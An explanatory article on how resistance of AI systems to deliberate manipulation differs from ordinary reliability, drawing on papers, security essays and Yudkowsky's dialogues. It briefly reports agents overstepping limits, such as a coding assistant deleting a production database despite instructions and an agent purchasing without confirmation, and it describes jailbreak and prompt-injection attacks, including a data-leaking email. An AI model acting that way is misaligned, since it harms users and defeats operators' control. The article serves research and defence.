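# Resistance of AI systems to deliberate manipulation, and how it differs from general reliability

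## What reliability and resistance to manipulation mean

Adversarial robustness, or resistance to manipulation, is how well an AI system performs on the worst inputs an attacker can find and submit. Manipulation here means deliberately choosing inputs to make the system act against the intent of its designer or user. Average-case reliability, a separate property, is how well the system performs over the inputs and faults it normally encounters, weighted by how often they occur. A spam filter that correctly sorts nearly all of an office's mail is reliable, but it may still let through every message from a sender who has worked out which wording gets past it.

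Machine-learning researchers began studying the subject in the 2010s, after they found that a small, carefully crafted distortion could make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture. Manipulation can now do more harm because companies connect language models to email, databases and payment systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of an airport luggage scanner to argue that designers should treat resistance to manipulation as a goal of its own. Some expect models to become more resistant as they improve, while others want the protection built into the system around the model.

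### Three ways to score one system

Here $f$ is the system, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the system's output is. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a chatbot, there is rarely a single correct answer, so an error might be any reply that breaks the developer's rules.

| Property | Formula | How the inputs arise |
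|---|---|---|
| Average-case reliability | $L_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Ordinary use |
| Reliability under distribution shift | $L_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$ | Use under changed conditions |
| Adversarial robustness | $L_A(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in A}\,\ell(f(x),y)$ | An attacker's choice |

$P$ is the probability distribution of inputs in normal use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. $Q$ is the distribution after a distribution shift, meaning a change in the inputs that isn't intended to make the system fail, such as a new camera, the first snow, or a different group of customers. $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker can find and submit, each with its correct output, and $\max$ is the largest loss in that set. A lower loss is better, whether average or maximum. If the loss on each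 input is either 0 or 1, reliability is one minus the average loss, expressed as a percentage.

The adversarial formula contains no probabilities, so an input's rarity gives no protection once an attacker can reach it. Even a perfect average doesn't rule out failure under attack, because $A$ may contain inputs to which $P$ assigns zero probability, such as a string of symbols that no customer would ever type.

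Suppose a system accepts 10,000 different inputs, all equally likely, and errs on exactly one. Its average loss is 1/10,000, so it is 99.99% reliable. If conditions shift and that input becomes ten times as common, reliability falls to 99.9%, a difference few users would notice. But if someone knows which input it is and can submit it, the system fails every time they do, and $L_A$ is 1. If the web form in front of the system rejects that input, $L_A$ drops to 0, although the system itself has not changed.

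Raising a system's reliability does not always make it more resistant to manipulation. If an engineer cuts the number of bad inputs from 100 to one, reliability rises from 99% to 99.99%, but the system is no safer against an attacker who knows the remaining bad input. If the attacker has to search for that input, the change helps, and how much depends on how many attempts he can make.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out the same contrast for image classifiers, using accuracy in place of loss. Ordinary accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$, the chance of a correct label on an image drawn from the distribution $D$ on which the classifier trained. Corruption robustness is $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)]$, where $c$ is a corruption such as fog, motion blur or JPEG compression,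 and its weight approximates its frequency in the world. For adversarial robustness they give $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ caps that size. (Read literally, one $\delta$ has to serve for every image. Researchers usually let the attacker pick a fresh one each time, which makes for a stronger attack.)

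Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes average-case training as accurate yet brittle and worst-case training as robust yet conservative. It proposes "probabilistic robustness", which requires a model to withstand most perturbations of an input, but not all. This is a sensible target when perturbations arise by chance, but an attacker who can choose them will look for the ones that still make the model fail.

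### Attackers and what they can reach

The adversarial formula depends on the set $A$, which engineers define by writing a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

For example, a traveller's goal might be to get a refund on a non-refundable ticket from an airline's chatbot. His knowledge is limited to the published refund rules, as he has never seen the chatbot's internal instructions. He has access to the chat window but not the booking database, and his budget is one free evening. $A$ grows if the attacker is instead a former employee who remembers the internal instructions, or a gang with a thousand accounts. Customers therefore learn very little from an airline's claim that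 its chatbot is "robust" unless the airline specifies which of these attackers it had in mind.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. For example, a spammer might open an account with the same mail provider as his targets and send himself drafts until one lands in the inbox. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, regardless of the defence. A filter can block every message on such a list and still fail to stop this spammer, because he writes his message after the filter is in place.

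A jailbreak, one of two common kinds of attack on language models, is an input a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose AI homework assistant won't write his essay might claim to be a teacher who needs a sample essay. If the assistant then writes it, he has jailbroken it. This does little harm, but using the same trick to get past a refusal that protects other people is more serious.

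In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them against the intent of the user, who is usually the victim. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. A crafted email could expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. According to Qi and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that such attacks blur the boundary between data and instructions. They add that the damage depends on what the system can do. An injection may make a plain chatbot produce misleading text, but the same injection may make a system with tools run code or send files out of the company.

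### Measuring reliability when nobody is attacking

Many AI failures involve no attacker. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) open *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with these incidents and ask why agents (language models that plan and act through software tools) do well on benchmarks but fail in use. They argue that a single success rate hides too much. They posted a first version in February 2026, and the conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

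Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they split reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How far accuracy holds up under tool faults, under changed data formats and interfaces, and under reworded instructions |
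| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many tasks pass without a rule violation, and how severe the violations are when they occur |

Each robustness metric is a ratio of accuracies. For reworded instructions it is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

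where $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy on paraphrases with the same meaning. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 40% to 36%, which keeps the metric apart from raw capability. The cap at 1 means that an agent earns no bonus for doing better on the paraphrases.

The team ran every task five times on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk, and dropped the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. To measure robustness, they had another language model write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations, and set the test harness to make tools fail with a probability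 of 0.2.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, though the perturbations tested cover only part of what agents meet in deployment. Many models still had trouble with reworded tasks. Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, improved noticeably, but on GAIA models did not get noticeably better at telling in advance which tasks would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

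This evidence is limited because it comes from two benchmarks, each run with one software scaffold, and because a language model judged the safety violations. The overall score also reflects a choice about what to include. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because a rare catastrophe would barely affect an average. The conclusion that accuracy does not automatically bring reliability seems sound for these tasks, but exactly how far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on the metrics.

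The study's scope statement limits reliability to behaviour "under natural variation and incidental faults" and explicitly excludes adversarial attacks, which the appendix lists as future work. The one partial exception is a safety check on τ-bench that flags an agent for giving in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority. It is only partial because the simulated customers are pursuing assigned errands, not searching for a plea that works.

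The omission matters because the ratio averages over paraphrases. An agent that succeeds on every task as originally worded, but fails on exactly one of the five paraphrases of each task, has a respectable $R_{\text{prompt}}$ of 0.8. A person free to choose among the paraphrases could make it fail on every task.

### One word, two properties

Long before AI agents existed, engineers defined reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a set length of time and under stated conditions of use. This definition requires an agreed notion of failure and an "operational profile", the distribution of demands on the system, which is the $P$ in the average-case formula. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply these for agents, since an agent may encounter arbitrary web pages, tools and instructions. They offer their metrics as a working substitute.

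Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more demanding. They hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Their envelope includes expected adversarial conditions, so an engineer who follows them may count resistance to a listed attack as part of reliability, while one who follows Rabanser's team will not.

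"Robustness" is used even less consistently. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed in 2019 that image research often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably, while speech researchers cared mainly about street noise and background chatter. Recent papers still use the word differently. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, without mentioning an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, uses the word for a system's ability to keep operating as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere.

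The Act itself draws the line elsewhere. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, while adversarial examples and data poisoning (tampering with the training data) fall under cybersecurity. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists draft European standards that follow the same division, one for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity. Auditors separate the categories less clearly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts data drift, component malfunctions and adversarial attacks under "technical robustness", and *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) groups sensor noise and typing errors with adversarial examples.

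Reliability and resistance to manipulation can share a heading without harm if they are tested separately. In its example of a track detector for an autonomous system, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides "lack of robustness" into malicious attacks and naturally occurring variation such as sensor noise. The developers may set the attacks aside only if they argue in writing that attacks are irrelevant to this use, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and the domain approves the argument. If the tests are not kept separate, a good result on sensor noise could be mistaken for evidence of resistance to attacks.

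The most useful current vocabulary comes from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners to establish what a robustness audit should contain. It defines "AI robustness" as a system's ability to maintain acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. The term covers both adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to cause undesired behaviour, and non-adversarial robustness, which concerns naturally occurring changes. On this account, a robustness claim has to name the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the standard for that behaviour, and the condition of the test.

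### Why evidence stays where researchers gathered it

Naming the condition matters because, as Owotogbe and colleagues write, evidence of robustness under one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. This is true even without an attacker. In earlier experiments reviewed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, training a classifier on one type of blurred image was not enough to prepare it for other types of blur.

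The gap between random disturbance and deliberate attack is wider, partly because an image contains so many values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 colour values. Random noise changes each one slightly in unrelated directions, so the effects on the classifier's output largely cancel out. An attacker who can compute how each value influences the output can change them all so that the effects add up, even if the total change is no larger. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites mathematical proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

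Conversely, a defence that fails against deliberate attacks can still improve general reliability. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, and found that it still made classifiers substantially steadier under common perturbations. Judging it by only one kind of test could have meant either trusting a defence that attackers could bypass or discarding a useful way to make classifiers steadier.

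Theory also supports this. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, is a training method that prepares a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, so in effect it assumes that the shift will be hostile. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), real shifts often do not follow the worst-case direction, and the model may then incur a penalty for guarding against distributions that never occur. That particular penalty disappears only when the shift and the worst case coincide.

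## The case Bostrom and Yudkowsky made

The luggage scanner comes from *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), a chapter of a Cambridge University Press handbook. The chapter surveys ethical questions about AI, from biased lending to the moral status of machines, and has only four sentences on manipulation. The text was circulating by 2011, the year given in the title of *LINK*, a post about it on the web forum Less Wrong. A commenter there guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the part on manipulation. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017, at much greater length.

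Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a machine that scans airline luggage for bombs must withstand people who deliberately search for flaws in it, such as a shape that stops the machine from recognising a pistol packed beside it. They write that resistance to manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, and nearly the defining one, but that it seldom appears in machine learning journals, which focus more on topics such as how an algorithm scales up on larger parallel computers.

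### From the bank to the airport

The reasoning behind these sentences starts earlier in the chapter, with the example of a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its algorithm never sees an applicant's race. But approvals for black applicants keep falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people from poor districts, but if it is a complicated neural network, the auditor may never find out why it rejects black applicants.

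Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude from this that when an algorithm takes over work with a social dimension from people, it inherits the requirements that society placed on them. In their view, designing a robot arm that doesn't crush passers-by is an ordinary engineering problem, like designing a sofa that doesn't catch fire. Replacing a loan officer is different, because applicants expect a loan officer to be fair and to give reasons.

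Airports expect a human luggage screener to be accurate, hard to fool, and hard to bribe, because smugglers will try both fooling and bribing. Smugglers can't bribe a machine, but they can still look for ways to fool it. This part of the chapter ends with a list of criteria for social functions that includes "incorruptibility", and resistance to manipulation is probably a scanner's closest equivalent.

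Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system that takes over a social function inherits the requirements of that function.
2. Some functions, such as luggage screening, attract people who search for flaws, so whoever performs them has to withstand the search.
3. Machine learning researchers mostly reward other things, such as scale.
4. Resistance will not arrive as a by-product of the things they do reward.
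5. Designers therefore have to aim for resistance expressly.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for the inheritance principle, use the scanner to illustrate their point about people who look for flaws, and assert their point about journals without support. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that resistance won't come as a by-product of general reliability, which they never state. An engineer might think that a sufficiently accurate scanner would recognise the pistol whatever lay next to it. That engineer could agree with everything in the passage and still see no need to make resistance a separate goal.

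The passage also gives no measure of resistance, so an airport could not use it to decide whether a scanner is resistant enough. It does not discuss the expense, delays or wrongly opened bags that resistance would bring. Four sentences in a survey can hardly cover all this, but anyone using the argument has to find the missing parts elsewhere.

The inheritance principle may even be too weak. It requires a machine that takes over from human screeners to be only about as hard to fool as they are, and they sometimes miss things. But human screeners differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. If a thousand airports install the same software, a shape that defeats one scanner probably defeats them all, and a smuggler who buys a used machine can practice on it in private.

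### What researchers had already done about it

The remark about journals can be checked against earlier work, because some researchers had been studying the problem for years. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the data do not react to the person analysing them. But spammers, fraudsters and network intruders change their behaviour to get past the classifier, so its performance can fall quickly once it is in use. At the time, the only remedy was for engineers to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand.

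Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game. They worked out the adversary's best strategy against a classifier, then built the classifier that does best against that strategy. In tests on spam, this classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. This is early evidence for the claim missing from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, since here ordinary training did not produce resistance and designing for an adversary did. But the evidence comes from spam filters in 2004, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew the classifier perfectly, which real spammers rarely do.

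Two years later, in *Can machine learning be secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) shifted the focus from fraud and spam to attacks on the learning algorithm itself. They classified the ways to attack a learning system, proposed defences, and gave a mathematical lower bound on the work an attacker must do. They presented the paper at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference, which fits the claim that the subject belonged more to security than to machine learning.

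Machine learning researchers were studying deliberate manipulation, though. In 2007 the field's leading conference hosted a workshop, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, whose organisers warned that adversaries manipulate training data and vary their techniques to defeat new systems. In January 2008 Laskov, one of the researchers involved, invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, giving spam filtering as the classical example (Laskov 2008, in *CfP*). The issue appeared in November 2010. According to the bibliography dblp, it contained an editorial by Laskov and Lippmann and four papers, on the security of learning algorithms, missing and corrupted data, attack code that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and web spam.

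The journal Machine Learning had devoted a whole issue to adversaries shortly before the chapter began to circulate. The journal had published about 250 issues by then, according to an article in the next issue entitled "The Machine Learning journal: 250 issues and counting". One themed issue in about 250 is compatible with the claim that the criterion did not appear "often", even if individual papers elsewhere in the journal would raise the count. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were roughly right about what the field rewarded, but readers could still get the wrong idea of what it knew because the chapter's reference list includes none of this work.

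In their paper for the special issue, Barreno and colleagues defined an algorithm for "secure learning" as one that performs well under adversarial conditions, and asked how to evaluate whether a system meets that requirement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter leaves this question open, so the paper would have helped them.

### Does openness help the attacker?

Besides resistance to manipulation, Bostrom and Yudkowsky want AI systems to be transparent to inspection and predictable to the people they govern. They compare predictability to *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds judges to precedent, which lets people write contracts knowing how courts will treat them. Either quality would also help a smuggler. If he can read the scanner's program or predict its verdict on any bag, he can work out in advance how to pack. The chapter doesn't discuss this tension between the two qualities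 and resistance to manipulation.

Cryptographers had faced a similar problem. In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Too many people build, carry and repair a cipher machine for its design to stay secret, and an army that loses the secret has to replace every machine, whereas it can replace a key in minutes. This became known as Kerckhoffs's principle. It also applies to scanners, because smugglers can buy one, bribe a technician, or keep notes on which bags the staff open. If the scanner is secure only while nobody does these things, the airport may lose its protection without noticing.

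Researchers who attack learning systems follow much the same rule. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), a study of attackers who tamper with training data, assumes the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker generally wouldn't know the data, but they could collect similar data, and the assumption yields a worst-case analysis.

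Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit a learned classifier perfectly, because a classifier usually has no key. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with a copy can search it for errors in private for as long as he likes. Under the principle, engineers should therefore test an airport scanner as though a smuggler had a copy, but they don't have to publish the weights. The airport can let an independent auditor inspect them instead, which would satisfy most of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for under transparency.

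Predictability helps someone manipulate a system only if he can predict its mistakes. A scanner that flags every pistol is completely predictable, but knowing this doesn't help a smuggler. Predictability is harder to reconcile with resistance to manipulation when a system relies on something people can easily fake. If the bank's algorithm favours certain addresses and the bank says so, applicants can borrow a friend's address. Keeping the rule secret would slow them down, but checking their income with employers would leave them much less to gain from a false address.

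### One kilobyte of input

Yudkowsky supplied much of the missing argument in two fictional dialogues from November 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a philanthropist called Amber asks a computer security professional called Coral why security needs to be a separate subject. Amber points out that programmers already try to stop their systems from misbehaving, and asks why it should matter whether the misbehaviour is a crash or a break-in.

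Coral answers with a calculation. Imagine a system that takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. The number of possible inputs is

$$2^{8000} \approx 10^{2400}$$

(more exactly about $10^{2408}$, but the difference does not matter here). Suppose that $10^{100}$ of these make the system do something its designer did not intend. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet as a share of all inputs it is only

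$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}.$$

If the system received a billion random inputs a second, the first bad one would turn up after an average of $10^{2300}/10^{9} = 10^{2291}$ seconds. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. In practice, tests on random inputs would never find a fault, and the system's average loss would be too small to measure. But if an attacker can find and submit one of the $10^{100}$ bad inputs, the system's adversarial loss is 1.

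The attacker can't find it by guessing blindly, since his guesses would be no more likely to succeed than the random ones. He needs information about where to look, which he might get from the program's code or from small differences in how the system responds. A lock with 1,000 dials of 256 positions each also has $256^{1000} = 2^{8000}$ combinations, only one of which opens it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a burglar can set them one at a time, in at most $256 \times 1000 = 256{,}000$ tries. At a billion tries a second, this takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Much of the work of attacking a system is finding a signal like the clicks, which shows when a guess is partly right.

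Yudkowsky chose the number of bad inputs in the kilobyte example himself and says only that an intelligent adversary "may" be able to find one, so the example doesn't prove that any particular machine is both almost perfectly reliable and completely vulnerable. Real inputs also aren't uniformly random. People pack bags in certain ways, and the bags a scanner gets wrong may be similar to those or very different. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a later book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on vague theory illustrated by parables and analogies. The kilobyte calculation is precise, but it is also an illustration, and only experiments on real systems can settle how often ordinary reliability comes with resistance to manipulation.

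### Selection without an enemy

Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer has to outwit someone who may be cleverer. Coral calls this almost right. An attacker's intelligence does not help him if the system has no way of misbehaving, because there is nothing for him to find. When a system does have ways of misbehaving, a process that selects for them is what matters. Malice is one reason such a process might exist, but there are others.

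Suppose an engineer uses an optimisation program that tries millions of bracket shapes and keeps the lightest one that passes a simulated stress test. If an error in the simulator makes some flimsy shape look strong, the program is quite likely to choose that shape because it is light and passes the test. A person drawing brackets by hand might never have come across it. This can happen even though nobody wants the bracket to break.

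This claim is broader than the one in the 2014 chapter, which concerns deliberate manipulation. Coral's argument covers any strong search over a system's possible states, whether or not anyone is trying to manipulate it. Yudkowsky wants the broader claim because he is mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, AI able to work across many fields as people do, which he expects to carry out powerful searches of its own. The narrower claim is enough for the luggage scanner, because smugglers do try to fool it. Someone could therefore reject everything Yudkowsky says about future AI and still accept his account of why random testing doesn't protect an airport.

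### Guarding an assumption or removing it

Coral calls the skill of building systems that survive such a search "security mindset", a phrase borrowed from the security writer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card for sending the company an address to mail them to. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail.

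Readers disputed this in the comments under the essay. Fred P objected that good engineers also think about failure, including deliberate failure. Pat Cahalan answered that engineers mostly study "unintelligent" failure, such as a flood that weakens the soil under a building, whereas security professionals study failure that an intelligent person has arranged. Cahalan also thought it often wiser to listen to the engineer, because natural accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than attacks. An operator with a limited budget has to consider that difference in frequency.

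Yudkowsky divides Schneier's security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" is the ability to imagine attacks and block them. The deeper skill is to notice which assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign the system to depend on fewer of them.

Yudkowsky's main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber, a character in his dialogue, suggests encrypting it as well. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must keep the decryption key somewhere, and the thief can look for that too. Both measures assume the thief will fail to read something.

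The better solution is for the computer to store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only the hashes, and typing a hash into the login page won't let him in. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect it, in case the hash function turns out to be weak, and would add a "salt", extra data mixed into each password before hashing, which makes common passwords harder to recover from a stolen file.

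Amber isn't convinced that hashing differs in kind from hiding a key. So Coral asks why anyone should stop at one hidden key. Why not encrypt the key with another key, and so on, until there are seven in seven different places? The idea sounds silly, and probability theory explains why. If $K_i$ is the event that the attacker obtains key $i$, his chance of obtaining all seven is

$$P(K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_7) = P(K_1)\,P(K_2 \mid K_1)\cdots P(K_7 \mid K_1 \cap \dots \cap K_6).$$

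Suppose he has one chance in ten of finding any given key. If the seven searches were independent, he would find all of them once in ten million attempts. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that he discovers a flaw that lets him bypass the file system and read the whole disk. That flaw would give him all seven keys at once, so his chance of success is at least one in a hundred, or 100,000 times the earlier estimate. An eighth key on the same disk wouldn't help, and it could make matters worse, because the code written to hide it might contain such a flaw.

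Yudkowsky accepts using several lines of defence, but he wants at least one to be sound by itself, with the others as backup. He grants that relying on two true assumptions is better than relying on one false one. He objects to stacking weak defences and multiplying their failure rates as if the failures were independent.

### Writing the assumptions down

Near the end of the dialogue, Coral proposes that a designer write down why a system is safe, using only neutral facts. This exercise comes close to the measure the 2014 chapter lacked. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it only restates the hope that the attacker fails. Coral would accept two statements together, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard it is to guess) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

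The second statement can be broken down further. Suppose the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker continues for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at a time. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so he gets at most about $7.8 \times 10^{11}$ guesses, safely below a trillion. If the password was drawn at random from $2^{50}$ equally likely ones, even a full trillion guesses would give him a chance of

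$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{50}} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about one in 1,100. A bank can decide whether that is good enough. It can also see what would ruin the estimate, such as an attacker with three million connections or a customer who chooses "password".

The password calculation works because the designer knows how many passwords are possible and can limit the number of guesses. Nobody has an equally simple account of why a learned image classifier would recognise a pistol beside any object a smuggler might pack, because neither the possible objects nor the classifier's responses to them can be described as easily. Yudkowsky has the same difficulty when he tries to write a similar statement about how training shapes a neural network, and he admits that his statement still relies on what he hopes will happen.

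His approach works better for the controls around an AI system. For instance, he recommends that an advanced system wait for an operator's approval before it uses a new capability. Having the operator watch and press a stop button if something looks wrong assumes that the operator is awake and faster than the machine.

### What it costs to start late

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel, is mainly about cost, which the 2014 chapter never mentions. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million for "merchant drones", flying robots that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets and use machine learning to set prices. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber asks what would happen if someone tricked the drones into giving money away, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do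 that.

Amber hopes to add security later, as one might add a password screen to an operating system. Coral says this is impossible because an attacker can reach whatever the system exposes, then whatever those parts interact with, and so on, so engineers have to build the whole system to withstand attack. They also have to build fewer features. Coral's example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers review their code unusually strictly, and which does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. For a novel product, Coral expects security to add at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less, and calls even this very optimistic.

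These figures come from a fictional character, and Yudkowsky offers no data for them. The comparison with OpenBSD at least concerns real software, and it suggests that designers have to give up some features to gain resistance. OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, and according to Coral they ended up with a system that is extremely robust in the ordinary sense as well as resistant to attack.

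Reliability does not imply resistance to manipulation, and the sequel explains why. Amber asks whether ordinary bugs would stop careless engineers before they had a product to sell. Coral replies that companies routinely fix every bug that bothers a significant share of users, and then ship. The remaining bugs appear only when someone goes looking for them. This is the closest Yudkowsky comes to answering the engineer who says that accuracy is enough. Developers test with inputs that resemble normal use, so they remove the failures that normal use would reveal and have no similar reason to look for the others.

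Coral accepts that this is often the right decision. If a product isn't connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data and can't hurt anyone, its developers may as well fix bugs as they appear. One reader went further in the comments, arguing that banks sensibly tolerate some fraud. Another suggested building a sandboxed copy of the drone system and paying people to break it, which would at least subject it to a real search for flaws. The reply was that companies already run such schemes badly, because they refuse to pay for flaws that seem minor to the person in charge.

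### Is the deeper skill a separate one?

Yudkowsky suspects that ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill are different talents, and that many people who have the first will never acquire the second. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, disagreed in a comment on the first dialogue. He thought the ability lay on a continuum, because the exam scores in his course had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack should have produced two. He also thought it harmful to tell beginners that they might be unable to learn.

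Maxwell had a more mundane explanation for insecure software. Most organisations, he said, don't even practise ordinary paranoia. One of his former employers suffered a large data breach, hired expensive consultants, and then neglected a basic step that would have prevented a repeat. At another company, an engineer used the standard function for printing text on a web page instead of the one that strips out malicious code, and an attacker exploited the mistake. A simple search of the code would have found it. Maxwell said engineers have little reason to look for such mistakes because nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack.

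Maxwell was also unconvinced by Yudkowsky's evidence from password rules. Many websites require a capital letter and a digit, which rules out some long, hard-to-guess passwords but allows "Password1!". Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that the designers lack the deeper skill. Maxwell pointed out that checking for a digit is much easier than measuring entropy, and that a programmer's job is usually to get the feature finished.

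Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. When Amber says that the difference looks like one of degree, Coral replies that real categories are often fuzzy, and that the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative. This is a weak answer about human talent. Maxwell's exam scores aren't decisive either, since a single peak in one class's scores on one exam of taught material could have many causes. But Yudkowsky's engineering argument doesn't need two kinds of people, because it rests on a difference between designs that a student can learn from a textbook. Hashing still helps protect passwords after a thief has read the password file, whereas protecting the file with hidden keys fails once he has the keys as well.

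If Maxwell is right, the case for making resistance an explicit goal is somewhat stronger. Companies could train their staff to pursue it, and his anecdotes suggest that engineers' usual incentives won't produce it.

### Whether machine learning resembles computer security

A more fundamental objection is that lessons from passwords and operating systems may not carry over to machine learning at all. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that machine learning is its own kind of thing, as strange to outsiders as quantum mechanics. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. They can train copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting changes together to get one that is good at several. They can usually double a model's size without adjusting anything else. Swapping the steps of a cryptographic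 protocol, by contrast, will probably produce nonsense or, worse, a security hole.

These examples show that neural networks tolerate disruptive changes. They are weaker evidence that the networks resist manipulation, because nobody chose the changes to make the model fail.

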